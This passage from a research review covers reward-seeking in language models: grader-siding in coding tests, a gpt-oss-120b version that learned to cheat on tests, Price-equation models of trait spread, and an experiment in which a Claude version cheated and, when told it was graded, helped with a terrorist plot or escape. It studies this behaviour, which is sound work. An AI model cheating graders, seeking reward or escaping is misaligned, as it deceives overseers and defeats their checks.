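Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to side more with the grader against users or developers, but the trend varied between tests. The models' preferences changed much less during training when the documents set users against developers or other authorities without mentioning a grader. In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues examined a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

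These results support Shah's concern that training can produce the wrong values. They don't show that the models want approval for its own sake, because a model might instead please its grader to avoid changes to its goals. They also don't show a model searching for plans that would deceive an evaluator, since the models only had to do what they believed the grader rewarded.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3 but did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The result is evidence against a general rule that such training creates reward-seekers, but it doesn't explain what made o3 different.

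Researchers have begun to work out why traits such as reward-seeking spread during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework is meant to help developers find and address the pressures that spread harmful traits.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies the same question with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in a trait's average level as

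Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where z is the level of the trait in each attempt, w is how strongly training reinforces that attempt, and w̄ is the average of w.

Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 10% of its attempts, and these succeed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the others. If training reproduces attempts in proportion to their success, the covariance between thinking about the grader and success is 0.009 and the average success rate is 0.51, so the share of attempts that involve thinking about the grader rises by 1.8 percentage points in the first round. If the success rates stay the same, that share reaches 81% after 20 rounds. Thinking about the grader doesn't have to be rewarded directly, as long as it is correlated with success. In a small simulation, *Trait Hitchhiking* confirmed that a trait can spread this way even when the reward ignores it. But a trait that never appears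 in any attempt can't spread, however useful it would be.

*Physics of RL* uses another simple model to study how the variety of training tasks affects this process. In the model, training on enough different tasks can make reward-seeking thoughts dominant even if they are very rare at first. The variety needed follows a power law, so each tenfold reduction in their initial probability multiplies the required variety by about the same factor. If real training works this way, making deceptive proposals rare at the start gives only limited protection.

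An experiment at Anthropic suggests that reward-seeking can also depend on the situation. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model then cheated on other graded tasks, but it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. It did these things only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

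This fits Turner's idea of values as influences that depend on context. But it is a bad sign for designs in which an AI submits its plans to an evaluator, because the AI would know it was being graded.
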